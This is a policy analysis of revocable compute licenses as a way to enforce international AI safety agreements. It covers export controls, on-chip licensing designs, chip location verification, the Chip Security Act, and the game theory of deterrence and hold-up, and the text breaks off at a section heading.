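# Can revocable compute licenses enforce international AI safety commitments?

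## What a revocable compute license is and how it is meant to work

A revocable compute license lets its holder, the licensee, obtain or use computing power for artificial intelligence (AI). The license expires after a set term, or the party that granted it, the licensor, can withdraw it. Compute here means the chips, data centers and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models. Several proposals for international AI agreements would make the license depend on a safety commitment, which is a promise about how a state or company develops or uses AI, such as a limit on the size of training runs, a required test or a pause. Revocation means withdrawing the license, or refusing to renew it, because the licensee broke its promise.

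Export controls already provide part of the mechanism for revocable compute licenses. The United States has controlled exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes extending those controls into a "Secure Chips Agreement". Under the agreement, only countries that an international agency had certified as following its safety rules could import state-of-the-art chips in quantity. A country that did not follow the rules would be denied these imports, but could ask for reassessment once it complied.

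Such a threat is easy to write into a treaty, but it deters cheating only if a government or company believes it and fears the loss more than it wants what it would gain by cheating.

### Why compute

AI development also depends on data, algorithms and skilled people, but regulators are drawn to chips because they are physical. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) names four useful properties of compute: outsiders can detect large concentrations of it, owners can exclude others from it, anyone can count it, and very few firms make the chips. A license depends most on exclusion. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect it from the network or the power supply. Nobody can cut off access to a published algorithm this way, as the US government found in the 1970s when it tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method.

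The amounts of compute are very large. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents of compute at the end of 2025. The H100 is an Nvidia data-center chip that analysts use as a standard unit. The biggest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), at New Carlisle, has about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment in operation, while the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. A gigawatt of server power typically costs $44 billion to build, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

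The AI chip supply chain depends on a few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced logic chips, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) lists only three makers of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Many steps in the chain have one to three manufacturers. Belfield compares this with nuclear trade, where each of the sensitive goods that exporting countries control has between 6 and 59.

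### Three kinds of access, three speeds of withdrawal

An **export license** is a government's permission to ship chips or technology abroad. Withdrawing it stops future deliveries, but chips that have already arrived keep running. The licensee therefore falls behind gradually, at a rate that depends on how fast everyone else is growing. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If a licensee's total stock would have grown at that pace, losing all new deliveries would leave it with 40 percent of what it would have had after one year and 16 percent after two. That is a serious loss for a company trying to stay at the frontier, but it does little to stop a prohibited training run that takes four months on chips the company already has.

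An **operating license** is a signed digital permission that a chip needs to keep working at full capacity after it is delivered and installed. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which each license unlocks a set amount of computation, after which the chip shuts down or slows until its operator obtains another. If a license covers a month's work, the licensor can end access within about a month by not renewing it. Shorter licenses allow faster withdrawal but make the licensee more dependent on a working supply of renewals. AI chips with such controls are not in use at scale, and *5 Plan A scenarios*, a LessWrong post on governance options, points out that existing chips would still need to be controlled some other way.

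**Remote access** covers everyone who uses chips or finished AI models housed in someone else's building. This includes OpenAI and Anthropic, which own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, according to Epoch AI. Five large American firms owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. A provider can close an account and stop the work almost at once, without special chips or customs checks, but it cannot take back a model that the customer has trained and copied elsewhere.

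Companies can avoid restrictions on one of these forms by using another. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* notes that ByteDance and Alibaba train models on advanced American chips in third-country data centers. An export ban on shipments to China leaves that route open unless the licensor also controls rentals.

The licensor can also vary. It may be a single government, as with today's export controls, a group of governments, or a rival. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes shared export controls that in effect require a license from an international authority. Under mutual licensing, each of two competitors can switch off the other's chips.

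### The license game

Stripped down, the arrangement is a game with five moves.

1. The licensor grants access in return for a safety commitment.
2. The licensee builds data centers and a business around that access.
3. The licensee complies or violates.
4. The licensor detects the violation, or fails to.
5. The licensor renews the license or revokes it.

The order of the moves creates an opening for hold-up. By the fifth move, the licensee has already spent its money on buildings that are worth much less without the license, and the licensor can use that investment to extract better terms.

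At the third move, let V be the value to the licensee of the licensed compute it has yet to receive, A the value of its best alternative if it loses the license, and G its gain from violating. Let q be the chance that a violation is detected, and r the chance that the licensor revokes the license after detecting one.

A licensee that complies gets V. A licensee that violates gets G, and then one of two things happens. With probability q × r it loses the license and falls back on A. Otherwise it keeps V as well. Violating is therefore worth

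G + (1 − q × r) × V + q × r × A.

Compliance is at least as good when V is no smaller than that sum. Cancel V from both sides and the deterrence condition remains:

**q × r × (V − A) ≥ G**

To deter a violation, the expected loss from violating has to be at least as large as the gain. Suppose licensed compute is worth 100 to the licensee, its best alternative is worth 40, the chance of detection is 80 percent and the chance of revocation after detection is 50 percent. The expected loss is 0.8 × 0.5 × 60, or 24, so the licensee gains from any violation worth more than 24. If the alternative improves to 70, the expected loss is again only 24 (0.8 × 30), even if revocation after detection is certain. Because the terms multiply, the expected loss is zero if any one of them is zero, however high the others are.

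For simplicity, the formula assumes that the licensee weighs expected gains against expected losses, which a frightened government may not do. It also assumes that a violator keeps G after getting caught. This is about right for a stolen lead or a copied model, but too pessimistic about deterrence when the licensor cuts off a training run halfway. Fast revocation can therefore shrink G as well as impose the loss.

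### What moves each term

**Detection (q).** Detection depends largely on whether inspectors know about the data center where the violation happens. For known sites, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) estimates that verifying rules on AI development could be possible within a few years of serious effort, using purpose-built monitoring hardware and a data center that both sides have checked. Violations at hidden sites are harder to detect. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds that facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, which draw about 10 megawatts, are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them, chiefly because satellites can see the cooling equipment. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and at 100, the facility fits in a 12-meter container. The paper cannot rule out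 deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. These thresholds come from a single open analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. But detection is getting harder, because as algorithms improve, a worrying violation needs fewer chips and a smaller building.

The **revocation term (r)** gets much less attention. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, half of which include kill switches, but their analysis ends at detection and doesn't specify the response. r is lower when the licensor would face lost sales, angry domestic companies, or possible retaliation. It is higher when the evidence is clear, the procedure is settled in advance, and the licensor can do without the licensee's business.

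**The value at stake (V − A).** Only the difference between V and A matters. V is larger for an operating license, which puts the whole installed fleet at risk, than for an export license, which puts only future deliveries at risk. A, the outside option, is whatever the licensee can get without the deal, whether domestic chips, smuggled chips, a stockpile or a different supplier. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, calls compute China's principal chokepoint in AI but warns that the advantage lasts only as long as policy preserves it. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to a US House committee, notes that four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in a single year, against $53 billion over three years for Alibaba. But his conclusion is conditional: the American advantage would be decisive if everything came down to compute.

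Fear of arbitrary treatment also reduces V. A licensee that thinks it has a one-in-four chance of losing access even if it complies has a quarter less to lose by cheating.

**The gain (G).** Skipping a costly safety test may gain a violator a few weeks' lead. At the other extreme, a violator might hope for a lasting advantage over everyone, including the licensor. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* considers this possibility under a US–China deal that pauses AI software progress while compute keeps growing. It uses the deal designers' estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes a runaway burst of AI-driven AI research about five times faster. After three years and a hundredfold increase, a burst that would have taken a year would take about two weeks. The response window, meaning the time a party has to act before a rival's violation becomes decisive, could then be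 too short to hold a few meetings. Losing future chips would not deter a violator that expects to win outright.

### Would the licensor really do it?

Game theorists call a threat credible if the party making it would still want to carry it out when the moment came. The standard way to check this is backward induction, which starts at the last move and works back to the first.

At the fifth move, if revoking would do the licensor 10 units of harm through lost trade and retaliation but prevent only 6 units of further harm, the licensor renews. The licensee anticipates this and treats r as zero, which makes the left side of the deterrence condition zero however good the inspectors are. The licensee then violates whenever it has something to gain. A licensor that foresees this has reason not to sign, or to sign only an agreement it would be content to see broken.

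Repeated play can make the threat of revocation credible. If the licensor deals with many licensees, or with the same one for many years, forgiving a violation teaches everyone watching that violations have little consequence. If the harm from that lesson is 5, the value protected by revoking rises to 11, which exceeds the 10 lost by revoking. The effect is weaker if each case seems special, or if a new government does not care about its predecessor's reputation.

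Repetition works through the future, so it matters how much the players value the future. Discounting expresses this with a number δ between 0 and 1: the worth today of one unit of benefit in the next round. If licensed compute brings v per round and the alternative brings a, and losses begin in the next round, then

V − A = (v − a) × δ / (1 − δ).

The licensee stands to lose nine rounds' worth of the difference at δ = 0.9, but only one at δ = 0.5. A company that expects the AI race to be over in two years is closer to δ = 0.5, and so is a government that fears losing office. The threat of revocation is even weaker if the licensee knows which round is the last, because by then there is nothing left to withdraw.

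### An alternative to force, or an empty threat

Supporters like revocation because it is stronger than a diplomatic protest but milder than an attack. O'Gara and colleagues argue that the capacity to enforce an agreement would make states more confident in each other's compliance, and so more willing to cooperate. The most ambitious version is Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a verified US–China deal, which Daniel Kokotajlo described in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. One of its principles is that progress should be reversible. If the deal collapsed, the compute built under it would be lost, through means that include kill switches controlled by the rival country.

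The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) rejects the premise, calling it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap. It argues that AI is a general-purpose capability and that the real contest is over industrial inputs. That objection applies to q, though less so for remote access, because a provider can close an account without a treaty. Forethought is more sympathetic to the plan and worries most about r, because in a mutual arrangement a country that punishes its rival expects to lose its own data centers in return and may prefer to race. Belfield concedes that conditional access would encourage smuggling and domestic chip development, and that countries denied access would see it as unfair.

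The power to revoke could also be abused. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on LessWrong, imagines China concluding that its economy depends less on AI chips than America's does, and triggering a mutual shutdown to gain an advantage. Radar can show whether nuclear missiles have been launched, but violations of the AI agreement would be judged by a panel of experts who disagree with one another. A licensor could therefore defend revoking on a pretext or hesitating over a real violation. The critique's main complaint is that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes short of a shutdown. One of the plan's authors replied that openness about research, combined with the mutual threat, would still be better than the status quo, and invited anyone with a better structure to propose it.

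## Engineering evidence: can a chip be made to need a renewed license?

Most parts of an operating license already exist in ordinary computers. Many PCs check a digital signature before they start, and Intel sells licenses that unlock functions on processors its customers already own. But no AI chip in wide use stops working when a license runs out.

The proposal to combine these parts on AI chips is recent. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, introduced the phrase "on-chip governance mechanisms" in January 2024. Knight (2024) reported in *Wired* that the think tank suggested a government or international regulator could issue licenses, renew them periodically, and cut off a developer by refusing to renew.

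### From signature to shutdown

The license is a small digital file that the license provider signs with a private key, a secret number that nobody else holds. Each chip stores the matching public key in memory that its owner cannot rewrite. The chip can use the public key to check a signature but not to produce one, so the owner cannot issue its own licenses.

In the version O'Gara and colleagues describe, the license file also contains two numbers. One is the chip's serial number, which ties the license to that chip. The other rises with each new license, and the chip rejects any license with a lower number than the last one it accepted, so an old license can't be reused after a newer one.

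Once the chip accepts a license, it adds the license's stated allowance to a counter. A meter runs the counter down as the chip works. When the counter reaches zero, the chip stops or slows down, perhaps by limiting only its memory transfers.

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) conclude that refusing to renew a license is the only reliable way to switch off a chip in someone else's building. The owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block a stop signal, but blocking a renewal would only cause the chip to stop.

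### Counting work instead of time

A license that expires on a set date needs a clock the licensor can trust, which is hard to provide because the licensee controls the building, the power supply and the network connection. A license that expires after a set number of operations needs no outside information, because the chip can count its own operations. The allowance doesn't run down while the chip is idle, but the chip isn't training anything during that time.

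A chip that performs at most 10¹⁵ operations a second can perform about 2.6 × 10²¹ in 30 days, so a license for that many operations lasts 30 days at full speed and 60 days at half speed. The licensor knows how much work the chip can still do, but not when the license will run out.

A licensee with 100,000 such chips and a fresh monthly allowance on each could perform another 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations after the licensor had decided to revoke. A US executive order once required developers to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations. Monthly licenses therefore allow too much computation to enforce a promise not to carry out one very large training run. Daily licenses would leave less than 10²⁵ operations.

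O'Gara and colleagues list energy use, memory transfers and clock cycles among the alternatives to counting operations, and many current AI chips already track several of these. Clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's circuits, are easy to count and roughly proportional to the work done in training.

### The main designs and their estimates

The quickest route would use chips that already exist. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) proposed adding licenses through an update to firmware, the low-level software that runs a chip's hardware. It estimated that existing AI chips could support this within a year if they had three fairly common features: a check that firmware is genuine, protection against reverting to an older version, and secure memory that keeps its contents without power. It also argued that manufacturers would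 have a reason to cooperate, since they might be able to sell licensed chips to customers that export rules would otherwise exclude. The one-year figure counts from when somebody decides to do the work, and more than two years later it is still only an estimate.

O'Gara and colleagues were more cautious in 2025. They called research on hardware licensing for AI "nascent" and left basic operating questions open, including how a provider would authenticate licenses across hundreds of thousands of chips and how small each allowance should be.

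Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose a more ambitious plan, which would put each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second, openly documented processor that monitors all data going in and out. This "guarantee processor" could require a license for all use, or only for certain actions, such as a very large training run by a developer that has passed an audit. It could also block the chip from operating unless the owner installed a firmware update about every three months. The researchers are confident that some variant is feasible, but they expect development to take several years and early versions to be less secure.

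The most detailed estimates of hardware overhead are for a design that builds the license check into the chip itself. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of small "security blocks" across each new chip, each controlling a simple but essential function. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or about 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100. Every block starts with a usage allowance of zero when the chip powers on, so an operator could not store licensed chips and use them after revocation.

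That cost is low, but it covers only the circuits. Petrie's paper focuses on defending against a secret private project with about a billion dollars to spend on tampering. Defending against a government that tampers openly is harder, and the paper treats it as an ambition. A license that enforces a treaty between states has to withstand that kind of government tampering.

### What chipmakers have built

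Intel On Demand is the nearest commercial precedent. It shows that a company can sell a processor and later unlock more of its features by license. But Intel's customers pay for extras, and few would spend large sums to avoid paying for them, whereas a state that had lost access to its AI chips might spend that much to regain it.

On AI chips, location checking has advanced furthest. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require a tool called Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The tool lets them verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US agency that administers export controls. It already covers more than 100,000 data-center chips, far fewer than OpenAI alone uses. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for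 Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), Fleet Intelligence infers location from server data and communication delay. In the general form of the delay method, a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with its own private key, and the server times the exchange. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from within 1,500 kilometers. Using several servers can narrow the area. Voltgrid News cites an estimate from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to tell which country a chip is in, but the method can't be used to determine what the chip is computing.

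Location checks are also cheap. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

| Capability | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Signature check when a device starts | Common on personal computers |
| License that unlocks processor functions | On sale from Intel |
| Counters for energy, memory transfers and operations | Many on current AI chips, but securing them for licensing is an open problem |
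| Remote check of an AI chip's identity and location | In use on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips |
| AI chip that stops when its allowance runs out | Published designs |
| Sealed guarantee processor that enforces rules | Published designs |

A location check could work as a license if it were connected to a mechanism that throttles the chip. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues describe chips that enter a restricted mode when they cannot confirm that they are in a permitted place. Whoever ran the timing servers could then restrict a particular chip by not responding to it.

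### The Chip Security Act

US legislators have so far focused on locating chips. A bipartisan group introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would require exporters to equip advanced AI chips with a "chip security mechanism" and to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the bill's central provision says that within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department must require a mechanism on exported chips that can reliably show whether anyone has illegally diverted them. The department chooses the mechanism, which may be a location signal or just periodic visits by auditors. In mid-November 2026, negotiators were still considering whether to include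 the act in the annual defense bill, whose final text was due in December.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, presents this flexibility as a strength because audits suit data centers with no outside network connection. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, and a smuggler with notice of a visit can move the evidence. The objection is sound, because an audit the licensee can predict adds little to q, the chance of detection.

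In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, has since said that Nvidia staff privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster is the only source for that account, reported in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), and Nvidia did not comment on it. Still, the company announced its Fleet Intelligence requirement less than three weeks later, which makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible.

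The committee's version of the bill requires location verification, but none of this requires a chip to stop working. In August 2025, Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* quoted a report that described the original bill as leaving open the possibility of remote kill switches.

### The dispute over kill switches

Nvidia accepts tracking for some customers, but it rejects remote shutdown outright. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that such controls would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and would damage trust in American technology. He cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with built-in government access that the US National Security Agency promoted in 1993. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the government access put users off. Reber also noted that Nvidia's chips run in medical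 scanners and air-traffic radar, where a mistaken shutdown could be dangerous.

While some US legislators were asking for more control over exported chips, China's Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips already contained a backdoor. The summons came after Washington had lifted its restrictions on selling the H20, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor says Nvidia*. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that the agency demanded documentation of the alleged backdoor and that Nvidia denied there was one.

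Part of Nvidia's case does not apply to operating licenses. Reber mainly objects to controls that work without the user's knowledge or consent. A licensee would know about the license before buying the chip, and Petrie, Aarne and colleagues want the whole design open to inspection. Reber also contrasts kill switches with optional software that the customer controls. Fleet Intelligence is software, but it will no longer be optional for neoclouds outside the United States.

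The warning about a single point of failure is harder to answer. Petrie's own list of risks includes the theft or destruction of the keys that sign licenses. A thief could issue unlimited licenses, and if every copy of the keys were destroyed, the chips that relied on them could never run again. Backups protect against destruction but give thieves more targets. Petrie suggests using separate keys for separate batches of chips, which would limit the damage from any one theft. Petrie also suggests licenses that last for days, which would give the operator time to restore a broken connection but would also let a violator keep using the chips for longer after renewals stopped.

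This is a form of security dilemma, in which the steps one side takes to protect itself make the other side less safe. The licensor sees the switch as insurance against a broken promise, but the licensee sees it as a way for the licensor, or anyone who breaks into the licensor's systems, to shut down the licensee's data centers. The licensee's sensible response is to buy elsewhere or build a domestic supply, which weakens the threat. If licensed compute is worth 100 to a buyer, and fear of the switch leads it to raise its best alternative from 40 to 60, the buyer would lose only 40 instead of 60 if its license were revoked, and this change happens before anybody has broken a promise. China's reaction to the H20 suggests that suspicion alone may be enough to prompt this response.

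Making the switch do less could ease the dilemma. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose a "baseline ruleset", a set of uses that stay available even without a license, such as computing on small clusters or running AI models that the authorities have approved as safe. Hospitals could keep their diagnostic software while developers lost the ability to train new models. A partial shutdown hurts the licensee less, but the licensor may be more willing to impose it. Suppose a violation has an 80 percent chance of being detected, and a total shutdown, which means a loss of 60 for the licensee, follows detection 20 percent of the time. The licensee's expected loss is 9.6. It rises to 16.8 with a partial shutdown that means a loss of only 35 but follows detection 60 percent of the time. However, the baseline has to be right from the start, because the licensor cannot reliably force owners to install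 corrections.

### Which terms a chip can change

Engineering most directly affects V, the value of licensed compute, and G, the gain from violating. It affects V by putting installed chips at risk, and G by using short allowances to limit how much of a forbidden training run a violator can finish.

The effect on r, the chance of revocation after detection, is less certain. Officials usually have to act to stop deliveries under an export license, whereas under an operating license the chips stop running unless officials renew it. This makes revocation more likely if the obstacle is delay or bureaucracy. But a licensor that fears retaliation can simply sign the next license, and requiring signatures from several states only changes which states' fear affects the decision.

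A guarantee processor could enforce some promises without an official having to decide whether to punish a violation. For example, it could block any training run above an agreed size. This works only for rules about the computation itself. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues give the example of an AI system that searches software for security flaws. The chip performs the same work whether the user intends to repair the flaws or exploit them. For promises that depend on purpose, q still depends on inspectors, informants and intelligence agencies.

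The circuits cannot lower A, the value of the licensee's best alternative, because chips from other makers and chips already sold without the mechanism would run as before.

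## Theory: bargaining after the data center is built

An operating license strengthens the threat of revocation, but it also makes hold-up easier, because it covers chips that the licensee has already paid for. Economists worked out the theory of hold-up for private business decades before anyone proposed licensing AI chips.

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) explains this problem with a printing press. A publisher rents the press for $5,500 a day. The owner spends $1,500 a day running it and $4,000 a day paying for it, and so breaks even. Once the press is installed, the next-best customer at that site would pay only $3,500. The publisher can then claim that business is bad and offer slightly more than $3,500, and the owner is better off accepting. The $2,000 difference between the original rent and the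 next-best offer is an "appropriable quasi-rent", income that the owner needed to justify the investment but does not need to keep the press running.

The owner can also hold up the publisher. A newspaper without a press loses money every day, so the owner can demand a higher rent by threatening to take the press away. Removing it might be illegal, but the newspaper would suffer long before a court ruled. Klein and colleagues suggest that this is why newspaper publishers generally own their presses and book publishers generally don't, since a book can wait for another printer. An AI developer in a race is vulnerable in the same way as a newspaper, because delay hurts it too.

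The fear of hold-up is costly even if no hold-up occurs. Firms keep standby equipment they would not otherwise need, hold larger inventories, and avoid investments that would tie them to one partner. *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, 1990) summarizes later work that formalized the argument. Grossman and Hart (1986) examined common ownership as a remedy, while Hart and Moore (1988) studied contracts that fix prices but cannot fix the investment itself. The general result is that the parties invest too little.

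### What the licensee has to lose

Suppose a data center costs 10 to build and is worth V = 15 to the licensee with a license and A = 4 without one. Before building, the licensee expects to gain 15 − 10 = 5. After building, it has already spent the 10, so it would give up as much as 15 − 4 = 11 to keep the license. If the licensor extracts half of that, the licensee ends up with 15 − 5.5 − 10 = −0.5. A licensee that foresees this won't build, and the gain of 5 is lost.

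This result depends on how sure the licensee is that it will be held up. If it thinks the licensor may behave well, it builds as long as it puts the chance of a demand for 5.5 below about 91 percent, or the chance of a demand for the full 11 below about 45 percent. A moderate fear of hold-up is therefore more likely to lead to smaller or more cautious projects than to none at all.

The same 11 makes the license useful for safety. By the deterrence condition, it deters a violation worth G = 3 whenever q × r, the chance of detection times the chance of revocation, is at least 3/11, or about 0.27. But it also gives the licensor an incentive to ask for things unrelated to safety, such as a trade concession or support in a territorial dispute.

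*States Held Hostage* (Carnegie 2014) describes a political hold-up problem, in which a state passes up a productive investment because the investment would help another state extract political concessions. In 1976, for example, the United States and Mexico discussed a natural gas pipeline that could have benefited both, but they failed to agree at the time. According to Carnegie, Mexico worried that once the pipeline existed, the United States could threaten to curb imports or even seize the pipeline unless Mexico met its demands.

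A licensor that gives in to this temptation also weakens its threat to revoke the license over safety violations. If it takes its 5.5 as a continuing charge on the data center, the license is worth only 9.5 to the licensee. The licensee then has 5.5 to lose by violating, and deterring the same violation requires q × r of about 0.55 instead of 0.27.

A slightly better outside option can help both sides. If the data center were worth 5 without a license, an even split of the remaining 10 would let the licensee break even, so it could afford to build. The q × r needed for deterrence would rise only to 0.30. Schnitzer's *Expropriation and Control Rights* finds a related pattern in foreign investment, where hold-up may cause underinvestment if the investor's outside option is too weak and overinvestment if it is too strong. Chip reserves also raise A, but a large enough reserve would leave the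 licensor with no threat.

### The ice-cream machine

Some businesses create this kind of vulnerability on purpose. Klein and colleagues describe the soft-ice-cream chain Tastee-Freez, which made its franchisees buy all the equipment except a patented feeder mechanism. It rented them the feeder for a dollar a month. A franchisee that let quality slip could lose the feeder, and the rest of the equipment was worth much less without it. This is very close to an operating license, because the customer owns nearly everything, while the supplier controls a cheap part that the rest needs to work.

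In 1983, the economist Oliver Williamson described such pledges as hostages that support exchange. A party that puts something valuable at risk makes its promise believable, so others become willing to deal with it. On this view, the 11 that the licensee could lose is a reason for the licensor to supply the chips in the first place.

But Tastee-Freez could also have abused its position, for example by terminating all its franchisees at once after they had built up the chain. Klein and colleagues think the value of the brand restrains a company from doing this, because nobody would pay much for a brand known for cheating its partners. A government has a reputation too, but it can't sell it, and the officials who damage it may leave office before the consequences appear. American chipmakers would lose customers if the US government abused its licensing power, which gives them a reason to lobby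 against such abuse, but how much this restrains the government depends on their influence.

### Who built it, and who controls it afterwards

In the data-center example, bargaining power passes to the licensor, whereas in the best-known theory of foreign investment it passes to the country where the investor builds. Thomas and Worrall trace this idea, the "obsolescing bargain", to Vernon's 1971 work. Before a foreign company opens a mine, the host government has to offer attractive terms. Once the mine is open, the company cannot move it, and the government can raise taxes or seize it.

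Governments have often changed the terms of an investment after it was made. Between 1960 and 1976, at least 1,535 firms in 76 developing countries had to give up ownership through expropriation, forced sales or forced changes to contracts. Yet their assets made up only 4.4 percent of the total value of foreign-owned firms in those countries, so most investments survived. Rich, stable countries have changed terms too. Britain changed its basic tax rate on North Sea oil several times, raising it from 45 percent in 1978 to 75 percent in 1982.

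Vernon's theory fits mines better than factories that depend on a steady supply of new technology. Thomas and Worrall cite a study of the Mexican car industry which suggested that power might even shift toward the foreign company, because local businesses came to depend on it and lobbied on its behalf. But they conclude that the obsolescing bargain still applies to manufacturing unless such effects are especially strong. A data center, like a car plant, depends on new technology, since it needs new generations of chips to remain competitive.

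If an American cloud company builds a data center abroad, the host state controls the land, electricity and taxes, so it can hold up the company in the way Vernon described. An operating license would partly protect the company, because the chips would soon stop working if the state seized the building. But the license would also let the US government stop the chips over a violation the company had no part in.

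Ownership also determines how much revocation hurts the party that made the safety commitment. The total loss in the example is always 11, but only the licensee's own share deters it. If the licensee borrows 8 of the 10, and the lenders can claim only the data center, the licensee keeps 7 with a license. Without one, the site is worth 4 and the lenders take all of it, so the licensee loses 7 of the 11. If instead a foreign cloud company builds the site and rents it to the licensee for 12, the licensee keeps only 3 with a license.

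| Who pays for the data center | Licensee's loss from revocation | Others' loss | q × r needed when G = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensee, with its own money | 11 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Licensee, with a loan of 8 | 7 | 4 (lenders) | 0.43 |
| Foreign cloud company, renting to the licensee for 12 | 3 | 8 (cloud company) | 1.00 |

Renting protects the licensee from hold-up, since it has no sunk costs and won't pay more than 3 to stay. It also nearly removes the deterrent. If the cloud company comes from the licensor's own country, the licensor has to inflict a loss of 8 on its own firm to make the violator lose 3. Loans have a milder version of the same effect, and a licensor whose banks financed the project will hesitate to revoke the license. A host government can restore the violator's full loss of 11 by guaranteeing the loan. The ownership terms of data-center deals, including those in the Gulf,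 therefore affect enforcement as well as profit.

### Narrow grounds for revocation

The obvious protection against hold-up is a contract that lets the licensor revoke only for listed violations. This works best when the rule is easy to state and check, as with a limit on the size of a training run. It is harder to write a rule against "dangerous" research that will still make sense after two years of technical progress.

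General Motors faced a similar problem in 1919, when it signed a ten-year contract with Fisher Body for closed car bodies. Fisher had to invest in specialized machines, so GM promised to buy nearly all its closed bodies from Fisher. That promise was easy to specify, but it allowed Fisher to overcharge. So the contract set the price at cost plus 17.6 percent, barred Fisher from charging GM more than it charged other carmakers for similar bodies, and required arbitration of disputes.

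Demand then shifted toward closed bodies, which made up more than 65 percent of GM's production by 1924. GM thought the price had become too high, and Fisher refused to build plants next to GM's assembly lines. GM bought the rest of Fisher in 1926. This account comes from Klein and colleagues, and other economists have since disputed whether Fisher exploited GM. Even if Fisher did not, the contract did not allow for how quickly the product would change, and AI is changing faster than cars did in the 1920s.

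Narrow grounds for revocation have a further weakness between states. A licensor that wants a concession can falsely accuse the licensee of a listed violation, just as the owner of the printing press could invent a breakdown. If the list is short enough to rule out pretexts, a licensee may find a dangerous activity that nobody thought to include. The licensor would then have no right to revoke, and r for that activity would be close to zero.

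### Arbitration

An independent panel could decide whether a violation had happened, but disputes take time, and delay hurts one side more than the other. Klein and colleagues give the example of Westinghouse, which canceled its contracts to supply uranium. Nearly three years later, the lawsuits were still undecided, and the customers that had settled had accepted substantially less than the contracts promised.

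If chips stop working while the panel deliberates, a licensor with a weak case can still impose a heavy loss, and the licensee may give in before the ruling. If the license stays in force and the panel takes six months, a violator can finish a four-month training run before the ruling. A partial shutdown that blocked only large training runs until the panel decided would reduce both risks.

A panel also needs a way to enforce its decisions. The United States helped set up an international center for investment disputes, whose judgments are legally binding. But Thomas and Worrall point out that the center cannot ultimately extract more compensation than the host country is willing to pay. A dispute between the United States and China has no equivalent of the officials a domestic court can send to collect a debt.

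International institutions can still help. Carnegie finds that the World Trade Organization (WTO) increased trade most between politically dissimilar states, which had the most reason to fear political hold-up. Membership also raised fixed capital investment, as one would expect if governments and firms feared hold-up less. This is encouraging for a compute agreement between rivals, the kind of states that gained most. However, a WTO member that loses one market can usually sell elsewhere, while a licensee that loses access to frontier chips has few other suppliers.

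Institutions that solve hold-up problems may also displace coercion into other policy areas, as Carnegie (2015) argues in *Reduced Effectiveness of Coercion*. A licensor that could no longer use chips to demand concessions might use aid or visas instead. That would be an improvement for AI safety, because the chip license would keep its full force against safety violations.

### Compensation

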